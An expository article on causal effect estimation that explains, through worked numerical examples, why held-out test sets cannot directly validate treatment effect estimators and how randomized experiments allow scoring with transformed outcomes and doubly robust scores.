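# Why held-out test sets cannot validate causal effect estimators, and what replaces them

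## What a causal effect estimator estimates, and how a test set checks a prediction

Causal effect estimation tries to measure how much difference an action makes, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure or how much a higher minimum wage changes employment. A causal effect estimator is a procedure that takes data on who received the action and what happened to everyone, and returns an estimate of that difference. Many estimators now contain machine-learning models. When people build such models for prediction, they usually check them by holding back part of the data, the test set, and comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes recorded there. The same comparison is not possible for effects because of how an effect is defined.

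### Six patients, with both outcomes in view

In an invented example, six patients might receive a drug. Three have a mild form of a disease and three have a severe form. The outcome is a health score one month later, and higher is better. For now, we assume we can see each patient's score both with and without the drug.

| Patient | Severity | Score without drug, Y(0) | Score with drug, Y(1) | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
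|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild | 17 | 19 | 2 |
| B | mild | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| C | mild | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| D | severe | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | severe | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| F | severe | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Y(0) and Y(1) are the patient's potential outcomes, and the drug's effect on a patient is the difference between them. The mean of the last column is the average treatment effect (ATE), which is 2 points here. Severity is a covariate, a characteristic that the treatment cannot change, usually because it was present before treatment. The mean effect among patients with the same covariates x is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), written τ(x). In the table, τ(mild) = 1 and τ(severe) = 3. A CATE is still an average, so individual effects can differ from it. The severe patients gain 3, 4 and 2 points, and only D gains exactly τ(severe).

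Giving each patient just two scores assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else receives the treatment, and that the treatment has no hidden versions of different strength (Imbens and Rubin, 2010, *Causality*, a draft chapter of their textbook). Vaccination violates the first assumption, because a vaccine does little for someone whose neighbours are all immune already. Both assumptions are easy to grant for the six patients and their drug.

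To give severe patients a better chance of getting the drug, a doctor draws lots separately in each group, with one dose for the three mild patients and two for the three severe ones. B, D and E get the drug. A month later, the hospital's records look like this:

| Patient | Severity | Drug? | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild | no | 17 | ? | ? |
| B | mild | yes | ? | 18 | ? |
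| C | mild | no | 16 | ? | ? |
| D | severe | yes | ? | 7 | ? |
| E | severe | yes | ? | 10 | ? |
| F | severe | no | 5 | ? | ? |

Half the scores have gone, and with them every entry in the effect column.

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential-outcome notation in a 1923 paper on crop trials, published in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He imagined one urn per crop variety, containing a ball for each plot of land marked with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others. Neyman showed that the difference between two varieties' average observed yields equals, on average, the true difference between their average potential yields. The variance of this estimate depends on how strongly the plots' potential yields under the two varieties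 are correlated, which nobody can compute directly because we never observe both yields on the same plot. For the next fifty years, statisticians used the notation only for randomized experiments. Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended it to nonrandomized data. Imbens and Rubin recall that when Rubin asked in the mid-1970s why no one had done so earlier, Neyman answered that causal effects outside experiments were too speculative. Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" to the fact that one can never observe both potential outcomes of the same unit, which makes it "impossible to observe the effect of t on u", where t is the treatment and u the unit.

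Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect for a single unit. The ATE equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and different people can supply information about the two means. How good that information is depends on how people came to be treated.

### Who gets the treatment

The propensity score, e(x), is the probability that a unit with covariates x receives the treatment. In the example where the doctor drew lots, e(mild) = 1/3 and e(severe) = 2/3. In a randomized experiment, the experimenter sets these probabilities and therefore knows them. In other studies, an analyst has to estimate them.

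Because the doctor drew lots within each severity group, treatment has nothing to do with the potential outcomes once severity is fixed. This property is called unconfoundedness. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, write it as

W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1)) | X,

where W is 1 for a treated unit and 0 for an untreated one, X stands for the covariates, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

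Imbens and Rubin give a small example of what can happen without unconfoundedness. Four patients can have surgery or a drug. With surgery they would live 7, 5, 5 and 7 more years, and with the drug 1, 6, 1 and 8, so surgery is better by two years on average. A doctor who knows all eight numbers gives each patient the better treatment. The first and third have surgery and live 7 and 5 years, while the other two take the drug and live 6 and 8. Anyone reading the records would see an average of 6 years after surgery and 7 on the drug, and would conclude that surgery shortens life by a year. The records don't show how the doctor chose the treatments. Unconfoundedness has this problem in general, and Holland describes assumptions of this sort as usually untestable. Randomization makes them credible by design. Without it, an analyst has to argue that the recorded covariates capture whatever drove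 both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Overlap requires e(x) to be strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of unit. If the doctor had given the drug to every severe patient, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and any estimate of τ(severe) would rely on extrapolation. Gelman (2017), in *Donald Rubin*, warns that estimates outside the region where treated and untreated groups overlap are highly sensitive to the choice of model. Unlike violations of unconfoundedness, poor overlap can often be detected by looking for kinds of patient who appear in only one group.

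### Three estimators

The simplest estimator subtracts the average outcome of the untreated from the average outcome of the treated:

(mean of Y where W = 1) − (mean of Y where W = 0).

In the hospital's records, the difference of means between treated and untreated patients is (18 + 7 + 10)/3 − (17 + 16 + 5)/3 = 11.67 − 12.67 = −1. The drug appears to do harm, although it helps five of the six patients and hurts none. Two of the three treated patients were severely ill, compared with one of the three untreated patients, so the difference mixes the drug's effect with the effect of disease severity. In an experiment that gives everyone the same chance of treatment, the groups are alike on average. Athey and Imbens note that the difference of means is then an unbiased estimate of the ATE, meaning it is right on average over repeated randomizations.

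Outcome modelling compares like with like. The analyst estimates μ1(x), the mean outcome of treated units with covariates x, and μ0(x), the same for untreated units, and then averages the gap over all n units:

(1/n) Σ [μ1(Xᵢ) − μ0(Xᵢ)].

Because the one covariate takes only two values, the model can be a plain average in each cell. For mild patients, μ1 is 18 (B alone) and μ0 is 16.5 (A and C), a gap of 1.5. For severe patients, μ1 is 8.5 and μ0 is 5, a gap of 3.5. Each group makes up half of the sample, so the estimated ATE is 2.5.

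Inverse-probability weighting leaves the outcomes unmodelled and corrects for the uneven chances of treatment. Each observed score counts in inverse proportion to the probability of observing it:

(1/n) Σ [Wᵢ Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Wᵢ) Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ))].

B had a one-in-three chance of getting the drug, so B's score counts three times, once for each mild patient. D and E count one and a half times each. The weighted average for the treated patients is (54 + 10.5 + 15)/6 = 13.25. Among the untreated, F counts three times and A and C one and a half times each, which gives (25.5 + 24 + 15)/6 = 10.75. The difference is again 2.5.

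The two methods agree exactly here only because the case is so simple. With dozens of covariates, the analyst can't take averages cell by cell and must fit models, often flexible machine-learning ones. Outcome modelling then depends on the fitted μ1 and μ0, while weighting depends on the fitted e, so their answers can differ. Statisticians call μ1, μ0 and e nuisance functions because the analyst estimates them only as a step towards the effect. Weighting also has a weakness where overlap is thin, because a patient who had a 1% chance of the treatment and got it counts a hundred times.

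Both adjusted estimates differ from the true effect of 2 by chance. The doctor's lots could have fallen in nine equally likely ways. Across those nine draws, the adjusted estimate ranges from 0.25 to 3.25 and averages exactly 2, while the difference of group means is always negative and averages −1.67. More patients of the same kind would narrow the spread of both estimators, but the difference of means would concentrate around the wrong value. An analyst who has only the hospital's records can calculate −1 and 2.5 but can't compare them with the true effect, so the argument for 2.5 rests on how the doctor assigned the drug.

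### Predicting the next patient's score

Suppose the hospital only wants to forecast the next patient's score, with the doctor treating people as before. From earlier patients it has derived a crude rule f that predicts 17 for a mild case and 8 for a severe one. The six patients can serve as a test set. Their recorded scores are 17, 18, 16, 7, 10 and 5. The rule's squared errors are 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 9, which average 2.67.

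That average estimates the quantity the hospital cares about, the expected squared error on a future patient, R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²]. The rule was fixed before anyone looked at the six patients, so if they are independent draws from the population that future patients will come from, each squared error is a draw from a distribution with mean R(f). The average of m such draws also has mean R(f). The test-set average is therefore unbiased for any such rule, whether it is a neural network or a guess, even if it doesn't resemble the true relation between severity and score.

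The test set also gives a standard error for the average squared error. This is the typical distance between the average and R(f) over repeated test sets, and it is about s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the individual squared errors. Here s is 3.39 and the standard error is 1.38, which is large because there are only six patients. With 600 patients and the same s, it would be 0.14. The calculation requires only that the patients are independent draws from the same population and that the squared errors have finite variance. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient or the doctor changes the rule for giving out the drug.

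Some of the 2.67 is noise that no rule could remove. Writing μ(x) for the true mean score of patients with covariates x, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(μ(X) − f(X))²] + E[(Y − μ(X))²].

The last term is the scatter of patients around their own group's mean. It does not involve f, so it drops out when the hospital compares two rules on the same population, and the rule with the lower expected test error is also closer to μ. A test set can therefore choose between models even though nobody observes μ. A lemma in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) bounds the error of a model chosen this way. For M fixed candidates with values between 0 and 1, and under mild conditions on the noise, the candidate with the lowest error on m held-out points has an expected distance from the truth of at most twice the best candidate's,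 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/m and grows with the logarithm of M. Going from one candidate to a thousand multiplies that extra term by about eight.

The margin of error is accurate in practice too. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), a benchmark study of methods for computing intervals around a model's error, found the intervals from a single held-out split "very reliable". Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the data, gives a better point estimate, but its folds share training data, and the resulting dependence makes its intervals less reliable. A single split measures the error of a model trained on only part of the data, so it tends to overstate the error of a model retrained on everything.

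Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, attribute the usefulness of out-of-sample comparison to two conditions: the data used for scoring are separate from the data used for fitting, and the analyst wants good predictions, not the value of some causal quantity. An analyst who estimates τ(x) can meet the first condition by setting patients aside. But the prediction score subtracts f(Xᵢ) from a recorded Yᵢ, and scoring τ(x) the same way would require subtracting it from Y(1) − Y(0), which is missing for every patient in the hospital's records.

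## Why held-out data cannot score an effect estimate directly

An effect estimate can be wrong about an individual patient's effect, the conditional effect τ(x), or the average effect, and these are different errors. In the full table of six patients, suppose a model predicts a gain of 1 point for mild cases and 3 points for severe ones. Its predictions match τ(x) exactly and average to the ATE of 2, but its squared errors on the six individual effects are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. A cruder model that predicts 2 points for everyone also gets the ATE right, but its mean squared error is 1 against τ(x) and 1.67 against the individual effects.

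Both models show the same gap of 0.67 between those last two errors, because for any estimate τ̂ that uses only the covariates

E[(Y(1) − Y(0) − τ̂(X))²] = E[(τ(X) − τ̂(X))²] + E[Var(Y(1) − Y(0) | X)].

The last term is the variation in effects among patients with the same covariates, which no such model can reduce. Both errors are called PEHE (precision in estimating heterogeneous effects), and papers don't always distinguish them. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) measures PEHE against τ(x). The survey *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses Y(1) − Y(0) instead and calls that difference the ground-truth CATE. On the six patients, a model with a perfect τ(x) scores 0 by the first definition and 0.67 by the second.

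Anyone with the full table could compute all of these errors. The hospital has only the half-empty table, and four separate obstacles prevent it from computing them.

### Individual effects

Imagine a perfect trial, with as many patients as anyone could want, in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. At least two worlds would produce these results:

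| Type of patient | World where the drug affects nobody | World where it affects everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 1/2 | 0 |
| Recovers in neither case | 1/2 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0 | 1/2 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 1/2 |

If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, a model that predicts an effect of zero for every patient has a mean squared error on individual effects of 0 in one world and 1 in the other. The trial's records have the same distribution in both worlds, so any score computed from them does too, and it can't be right in both. The records also have this distribution in the worlds in between. If a share t of patients recovers either way, where t can be anything from 0 to 1/2, then 1/2 − t are helped, 1/2 − t are harmed, and the model's error is 1 − 2t.

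*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes the same puzzle in an online experiment where the click rate is 50% under both versions of a page. Kallus proves that the fraction of people a change harms can be determined from data only if, within practically every covariate group, the outcome under one of the two treatments doesn't vary. Covariates can still narrow the range. The largest harmed fraction compatible with the data is the average of min(μ0(x), 1 − μ1(x)), which is 50% in the trial above. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% recovery rate in both arms and the other with a 10% rate in both. The maximum then falls to 10%, and the error of the zero prediction can be at most 0.2.

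The range of individual effects that fit the data is usually too wide to be informative about one person. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, worked out which statements about individual effects must be true given the results of a very large randomized trial with a yes-or-no outcome and no covariates. If the recovery rates in both arms lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid 95% prediction interval runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible effect.

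For numerical outcomes the result is more restrictive. In ordinary prediction, conformal prediction uses held-out records to build intervals that contain a new outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whatever the distribution of the data. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) shows that any method guaranteeing such coverage for individual effects, under every distribution that satisfies unconfoundedness and overlap, must produce intervals of infinite expected length. Part of the argument needs no covariates. There is some chance, perhaps tiny, that every patient in the sample goes untreated. The treated outcomes could then be anything, so the individual effect could equal any number y. To keep its guarantee, the method must include y in its interval with some minimum probability. The same minimum applies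 to every y, so the expected length is infinite.

Tao and colleagues also give a method that produces finite intervals under extra assumptions. The most important is that a patient's two potential outcomes are independent given the covariates. No record holds both outcomes, so nobody can check that assumption against the data.

Most analysts therefore settle for τ(x), which can hide variation in individual effects. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, illustrates this with a model in which a patient's effect is 1 + x + z, where x is recorded and z isn't. When the correlation between x and z is −1/3, z offsets x on average and τ(x) equals 1 for everybody. Even a perfect estimate of τ(x) would then make the drug look equally helpful to every patient, although the individual effects have a standard deviation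 of about 2.8 and roughly 36% of them are negative.

### Hidden confounding

Changing the target to τ(x) or the ATE is enough in the trial, where the two arms estimate μ1 and μ0 without bias. Suppose instead that the hospital has records from ordinary practice, with no covariates. Half the patients took a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. These records could come from any of the following worlds.

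In World A, patients took the drug at random and it raises everyone's chance of recovery by 0.2.

In World B, the drug has no effect. Half the patients have an unrecorded trait, perhaps good general health, and recover with probability 2/3. The other half recover with probability 1/3. Doctors noticed the trait and gave the drug to 80% of the patients who had it and 20% of those who didn't. The recovery rate is therefore 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6 among treated patients and 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4 among untreated patients.

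World C has the same trait and the same doctors, but the drug is harmful. Recovery rates without the drug are 0.8 for patients with the trait and 0.3 for the others, and the drug lowers them to 0.7 and 0.2. Treated patients recover at a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and untreated patients at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

In all three worlds, 30% of the records show a treated patient who recovered, 20% a treated patient who didn't, 20% an untreated patient who recovered and 30% an untreated patient who didn't. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for treated patients and 0.4 for untreated ones, which implies an effect of 0.2. Under current practice, its expected squared error on held-out outcomes is 0.24 in every world, the lowest any model could reach without knowing the trait. But its effect estimate is exactly right in World A, off by 0.2 in World B, and has the wrong sign in World C. With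 more held-out records, we could estimate the 0.24 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which world we were in.

The three worlds show why Holland described assumptions like unconfoundedness as usually untestable. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) develops a partial check. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) tests the assumption with a second dataset from a randomized trial. However, *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that trial data can show that an estimate of τ(x) is biased but can't confirm that one is sound without further assumptions.

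An unrecorded variable that influences treatment can cause a large error in the effect estimate even when the analyst does everything else right. Vegetabile ran a simulation 1,000 times with 2,500 records each, fitting a regression of the correct form. The mean squared error of the estimated τ(x) was at most 0.02 when the unrecorded variable z didn't influence who got treated, and 5.7 when it did.

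### The average effect is a single number

Suppose now that the hospital wants only the ATE. It can validate a prediction rule on 600 patients by comparing the predictions with their 600 recorded outcomes, but no patient's record contains the ATE to compare an estimate with. The hospital can instead split its records, estimate the ATE on each half and see whether the two estimates agree.

Estimates from two halves of the data can agree closely and both be wrong. On patients like the six in the table, the crude difference of means converges to −1.67 as the sample grows. Suppose the hospital has 6,000 such patients, treated by the same lottery, and splits them into halves of 3,000. Each half gives an estimate near −1.67, with a standard error of about 0.2. The squared gap between the two estimates averages about 0.08, but the squared error of either one from the true effect is about 13.4. The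 gap measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, because both halves have the same bias.

Rothenhäusler (2020), in *Model selection for estimation of causal parameters*, writes down what a comparison across halves needs in order to measure error. Call the candidate's estimate from the training half θ̂, and let θ̂₀ be the estimate that some benchmark method gives on the held-out half. If the benchmark is unbiased, then

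E[(θ̂ − θ̂₀)²] = E[(θ̂ − ATE)²] + Var(θ̂₀).

The first term on the right is the error we want to measure. The cross term vanishes because the halves are independent and the benchmark is right on average. If the benchmark has a bias of b, the comparison instead measures the candidate's distance from ATE + b. If the difference of means is both candidate and benchmark, the bias cancels and only sampling noise is left. The analyst therefore needs an estimator already known to be unbiased, and outside an experiment that unbiasedness is in doubt.

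Even with an unbiased benchmark, the score is very noisy, because a held-out half yields only one squared gap, while a prediction test set yields hundreds of squared errors. If the same unbiased, roughly normal estimator has variance V on each of two equal halves, the squared gap averages 2V with a standard deviation of 2√2 V, about 2.8V, so a single draw is a poor guide to V. Averaging the squared gaps over several folds helps somewhat. Rothenhäusler's proposal compares candidate and benchmark on the full sample and corrects for estimated noise, which in large samples is at least as stable as splitting. It also assumes the benchmark is unbiased.

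### Accurate outcomes, inaccurate effects

Choosing between outcome models by their factual error, meaning their error in predicting recorded outcomes, can pick the wrong model for estimating an effect even with unlimited test data. It is still common to score models this way and trust the effect estimate if they predict well, because recorded outcomes are available.

The severe patients average 8 points with the drug and 5 without, an effect of 3. One model predicts 9 and 4, so it is 1 too high for treated patients and 1 too low for untreated ones. Another predicts 11 and 8, which is 3 too high for both. Ignoring the scatter of patients around their group mean, which is the same for both models, the first has a squared factual error of 1 and the second has 9. The first model therefore scores much better on a test set, but its estimated effect is 5, off by 2, while the second model's estimate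 is exactly 3. A third model that predicts 6 with the drug and 7 without has a squared factual error of 4, so it also scores better than the second model, even though it implies that the drug does harm. Curth and van der Schaar make the general point that errors in the two predictions add up in the effect estimate when they have opposite signs and cancel when they have the same sign.

In symbols, let δ₁ and δ₀ be the errors of a model's predictions of μ1(x) and μ0(x). The squared error of the effect is

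(δ₁ − δ₀)² = δ₁² + δ₀² − 2δ₁δ₀,

whereas the expected factual error at x, apart from the scatter, is e(x)δ₁² + (1 − e(x))δ₀². The product δ₁δ₀ decides whether the errors cancel, and it never enters a factual score, because each record tests only one of the two predictions.

Factual accuracy does limit the effect error. If unconfoundedness holds, the squared effect error at x is at most the factual error there (again without the scatter) divided by e(x)(1 − e(x)). With even chances of treatment, the limit is 4 times the factual error, and the model that predicts 9 and 4 reaches it. When only 1% of such patients get treated, the limit is about 101 times the factual error, so a model can predict very well on the test set and still be badly wrong about the effect. An analyst also can't apply the bound directly, because the test error includes an unknown amount of scatter.

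Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, use a simulation to show how thin overlap causes this problem. The simulated treatment lowers mortality mainly for patients in poor health, few of whom go untreated. A random forest (a flexible model that averages many decision trees) predicts outcomes better than a linear model but gives worse effect estimates. Where untreated patients are scarce, the forest's fit depends mostly on the treated ones, while the linear model extrapolates more sensibly even though its form is wrong. The paper also compares model selection criteria across many simulations and three health datasets. Mean squared error on outcomes performed worst, and reweighting it by the propensity score helped little in most cases.

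Choosing covariates by predictive accuracy has the same weakness. Athey and Imbens warn that dropping a covariate strongly related to treatment can substantially bias the effect estimate, even if the covariate is only modestly related to the outcome. Suppose a trait raises the outcome by 1 point, the remaining noise has a variance of 100, and 90% of treated patients have the trait, compared with 10% of untreated patients. The expected squared error is 100 for the full model and 100.09 for a model that omits the trait. Few test sets could detect that difference, but omitting the trait biases the estimated effect upward by 0.8, so a true effect of 1 would be estimated as 1.8 on average.

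Many recent methods estimate τ(x) directly without predicting the two outcomes, so they have no outcome prediction to compare with the observed outcome and can't get a factual score.

### What randomization removes

If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, no trait, recorded or not, can influence that decision, so World B and World C are impossible and there is no hidden confounding. Randomization also provides the unbiased benchmark that a split-sample check of the ATE requires, although the benchmark is as noisy as before.

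Factual error is only a little more trustworthy in an experiment. When everyone has the same chance of treatment, the treated and untreated groups have similar covariates, so a model is no longer scored mostly on one kind of patient. But the earlier example, in which one model was off by +1 and −1 and another by +3 twice, could also occur in a perfectly randomized trial. Curth and van der Schaar treat the conflict between predicting outcomes well and predicting their difference well as a separate challenge, which persists with limited data or a misspecified model even when the groups match. Randomization doesn't reveal individual effects either, since the earlier trial in which half of each arm recovered was already randomized.

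Held-out outcomes give an unbiased score for a prediction, but Athey and Imbens write that for the error of an estimated τ(x) there is "no simple, model-free unbiased estimate of this criterion in observational studies". An analyst who assumes unconfoundedness and estimates the propensity score can build a score for τ̂, but that score depends on how well the propensity model fits. In an experiment the propensity score is known, which is enough to compare two models even though neither can be scored alone.

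### Data that nobody designed

*No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) makes a stronger claim about data that people generate in daily life, such as film ratings on a website. It proves that held-out validation can fail on such data for any estimator of a model's error, including the reweighted estimators that causal inference uses.

Nickel represents the world as a table with users as rows, films as columns, and the rating each user would give each film in the cells. The table has rank at most k, which means roughly that k numbers describe each user, k numbers describe each film, and a rating combines the two sets. Only some cells are recorded, because people choose what to watch and rate. The analyst wants to know a model's average error over all cells, weighted equally.

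The result depends on whether every user and every film belongs to the k-core, the largest group in which each member has at least k recorded ratings with other members. Nickel treats all tables of rank k or less that agree with the recorded ratings as equally likely. If some users or films are outside the k-core, then under squared error and a broad family of related losses, the probability that an estimate of the model's error comes within any fixed margin of the true error is zero. For example, suppose k = 2 and a user has rated only one film. Two unknown numbers describe that user's taste, but the rating gives only one equation for them, so the user's other ratings could be nearly anything.

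The main theorem also assumes that the number of ratings per user follows a power law, with a few very active users and many who rate little. The expected number of users for whom validation can work then shrinks as a power of the rank k. With parameters matching the Book-Crossing dataset of book ratings, at most 58.8% of users qualify at rank 10, 11.3% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. Collecting more ratings in the same way is inefficient, because most new ratings come from users who already have many.

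The theorem's relevance to real data depends on its assumption that all tables are equally likely. The set of tables is unbounded, so almost all of it lies arbitrarily far from any given model, which is why the probability is zero. Real film ratings, however, stop at five stars. In a more concrete illustration of the problem, Nickel fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to the same recorded ratings from MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, all with negligible error. On the unrecorded cells, the median gap between two tables ranged from 23% to 49% of the full range of values, depending on the pair.

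Potential outcomes also form a table, with a row for each patient and a column for each of the two treatments. The table has rank 2 unless one column is a multiple of the other. Each patient has only one filled cell, so every patient lies outside the 2-core. The hospital can still estimate an outcome model's average squared error over both columns because its doctor assigned treatments by drawing lots. Nickel holds the records fixed and averages over all the tables that could lie behind them, whereas randomization lets the analyst hold the table fixed and average over the possible treatment assignments. Each patient's treated cell had a known chance e(x) of being visible, and the other cell had chance 1 − e(x). Weighting each recorded squared error by the inverse of its cell's chance therefore gives an unbiased estimate, whatever the hidden cells contain. The error of the effect also depends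 on the product δ₁δ₀, which is still missing. When users volunteer ratings, the chances are unknown and some may be zero.

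## Scoring effect estimates on data from a randomized experiment

In a randomized experiment, the analyst knows every patient's propensity score, e(x), and can use it to turn each patient's one recorded outcome into a number that averages to the treatment effect. These numbers are far off for individual patients, but with enough test patients the analyst can use them to tell which of two models is closer to τ(x), or to check something narrower, such as whether a model picks the right patients to treat first. This assumes that the models were fitted to other data, such as an earlier trial or a part of this one that the analyst set aside.

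### A stand-in for the missing effect

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define a transformed outcome,

Y* = WY/e(X) − (1 − W)Y/(1 − e(X)),

where W is again 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one. This is one patient's term in the average that inverse-probability weighting takes over the whole sample.

In the hospital's records, patient B's transformed outcome is 18/(1/3) = 54. The values for A to F are −25.5, 54, −24, 10.5, 15 and −15. They are very poor estimates of individual effects (the drug had no effect on B, for example), but they average 1.5 for the mild patients, 3.5 for the severe ones and 2.5 overall. Weighting and outcome modelling gave the same estimates earlier.

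The reason is that the mean of Y* among patients with covariates x is exactly τ(x). For treated patients Y is Y(1), so WY always equals WY(1). The lottery makes W independent of Y(1) among patients with the same x, which means that the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[WY/e(x) | x] = E[W | x] · E[Y(1) | x] / e(x) = e(x) · μ1(x) / e(x) = μ1(x).

The same steps give μ0(x) for the second part of Y*, and the difference is τ(x). The proof relies on the lottery and the correct value of e(x), but not on any assumption about how outcomes depend on covariates. Statisticians call a variable whose mean given x is τ(x) a pseudo-outcome.

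### Comparing two models

With Y* in place of the missing effect, the analyst can compute a loss for any model τ̂ on the test set, the average of (Y* − τ̂(X))². Its expected value splits in two, like the squared error of a prediction:

E[(Y* − τ̂(X))²] = E[(τ(X) − τ̂(X))²] + E[(Y* − τ(X))²].

The first term on the right is the error we want to know. The second is the scatter of Y* around τ(x), which is the same for every model. Separating the two for a single model would require knowing τ, but comparing two models doesn't. If the models predict a(X) and b(X), the difference between their errors is

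E[(τ − b)²] − E[(τ − a)²] = E[b² − a² − 2τ(b − a)].

The unknown τ² appears in both errors and cancels in their difference. This matters because the square of Y* does not average to τ². The remaining expression contains τ only once, multiplied by predictions the analyst already has, so Y* can replace τ there without changing the average.

Suppose every patient scores 10 without a drug and 12 with it, and a coin toss decides who gets it. Y* is then 24 for every treated patient and −20 for every untreated one. Model A predicts an effect of 2 for everybody, which is exactly right, and its loss is 22² = 484 in both arms. Model B predicts 5, and its loss is 19² = 361 for treated patients and 25² = 625 for untreated ones, an average of 493. The gap of 9 between the two losses equals the true difference in squared error, which is 9 for B and 0 for A. But the loss of 484 alone doesn't show that model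 A is perfect.

The gap is also hard to detect. B's loss minus A's is −123 for each treated patient and 141 for each untreated patient, so it averages 9 with a standard deviation of 132. With about 830 test patients, a gap of 9 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the measured gap has about a 50% chance of passing it. An 80% chance requires about 1,700 patients. With 100 test patients, the wrong model has the lower loss whenever the coin flips assign 54 or more of them to treatment, which happens about one time in four.

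### Removing the noise

All of this noise comes from the coin flip, because outcomes in the example don't vary within an arm. Athey and Imbens use the same case to show that Y* wastes information. Comparing treated and untreated patients directly gives the effect without error in this case, yet Y* still takes two values that are far apart.

The size of the jump depends on things unrelated to the drug's effect. If the hospital added 100 points to every score, the drug would still add 2 points, but the number of test patients needed would rise from 830 to about 84,000. If the hospital kept the original scores and gave the drug to one patient in ten, it would need about 2,640 test patients.

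Athey and Imbens suggest matching as one remedy. The analyst picks a treated test patient, finds the untreated test patient with the closest covariates, and subtracts one outcome from the other. In the example, every pair gives a difference of exactly 2. Real patients in a pair differ somewhat, which biases the comparison, and finding the matches takes a lot of computation.

The more common remedy is the doubly robust score, which uses estimates μ̂1 and μ̂0 of the two mean outcomes:

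Γ = μ̂1(X) − μ̂0(X) + W(Y − μ̂1(X))/e(X) − (1 − W)(Y − μ̂0(X))/(1 − e(X)).

Γ takes the effect implied by the outcome models and corrects it with their error on the recorded outcome, scaled up by the same weights as in Y*. If both outcome models predict zero for every patient, Γ equals Y*. If they predict 12 and 10, the correct values in the example, the corrections are zero and Γ is 2 for every patient. Model A then has a loss of 0 and model B a loss of 9 on each patient, with no noise.

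Real outcomes vary around their means. If each outcome does so with a standard deviation of 3, the comparison requires about 890 patients using Y*, or about 62 using Γ with perfect outcome models.

The comparison is right on average even if the outcome models are poor. Suppose outcomes again have no scatter and both predictions are 1 point too high, at 13 and 11. Γ is then 0 for treated patients and 4 for untreated ones, which still averages 2. The losses of A and B average 4 and 13, so the gap is still 9, and about 7 patients are enough to detect it.

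This is because, when e(x) is known, Γ equals the transformed outcome of Y − m(X), where m = (1 − e)μ̂1 + eμ̂0. Subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's covariates changes Y(1) and Y(0) by the same amount, so it can't change the effect. The outcome models affect the noise only through m. An outcome model that predicts 11 for everyone, with or without the drug, therefore removes the noise in the example as completely as the correct one, although it implies that the drug does nothing. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) find that the same mixture is the best baseline to subtract in a closely related loss.

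Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) state in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* that for the score to be exactly unbiased in a trial, the analyst must fit the outcome models on data that don't include the patient being scored. A flexible model fitted on the test outcomes could reproduce them perfectly. The corrections would then be zero, and Γ would equal the effect the model implied. Cross-fitting meets the condition and still uses every patient. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with outcome models fitted on the other four. The term "doubly robust" refers to studies where the propensity score is also estimated, and the guarantee is weaker in those studies.

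### Best linear predictor and sorted groups

A model that scores better than another may still be poor. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that with many covariates, no method is guaranteed to get close to τ(x), even in large samples, unless the analyst makes assumptions that the data can't test, such as that only a few covariates matter. They therefore treat τ̂ as a possibly biased and noisy proxy, and use the test data to measure how the true effects relate to it.

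Their first measure is the best linear predictor of τ(X) from τ̂(X), the straight line

β₁ + β₂(τ̂(X) − E[τ̂(X)]), with β₂ = Cov(τ(X), τ̂(X)) / Var(τ̂(X)).

The intercept β₁ is the ATE. The slope β₂ is 1 if a one-point difference in predicted effects corresponds, on average, to a one-point difference in true effects. It is 0 if the predictions are pure noise or if the effect is the same for everybody. Rejecting β₂ = 0 therefore shows that effects vary and that the predictions capture some of that variation.

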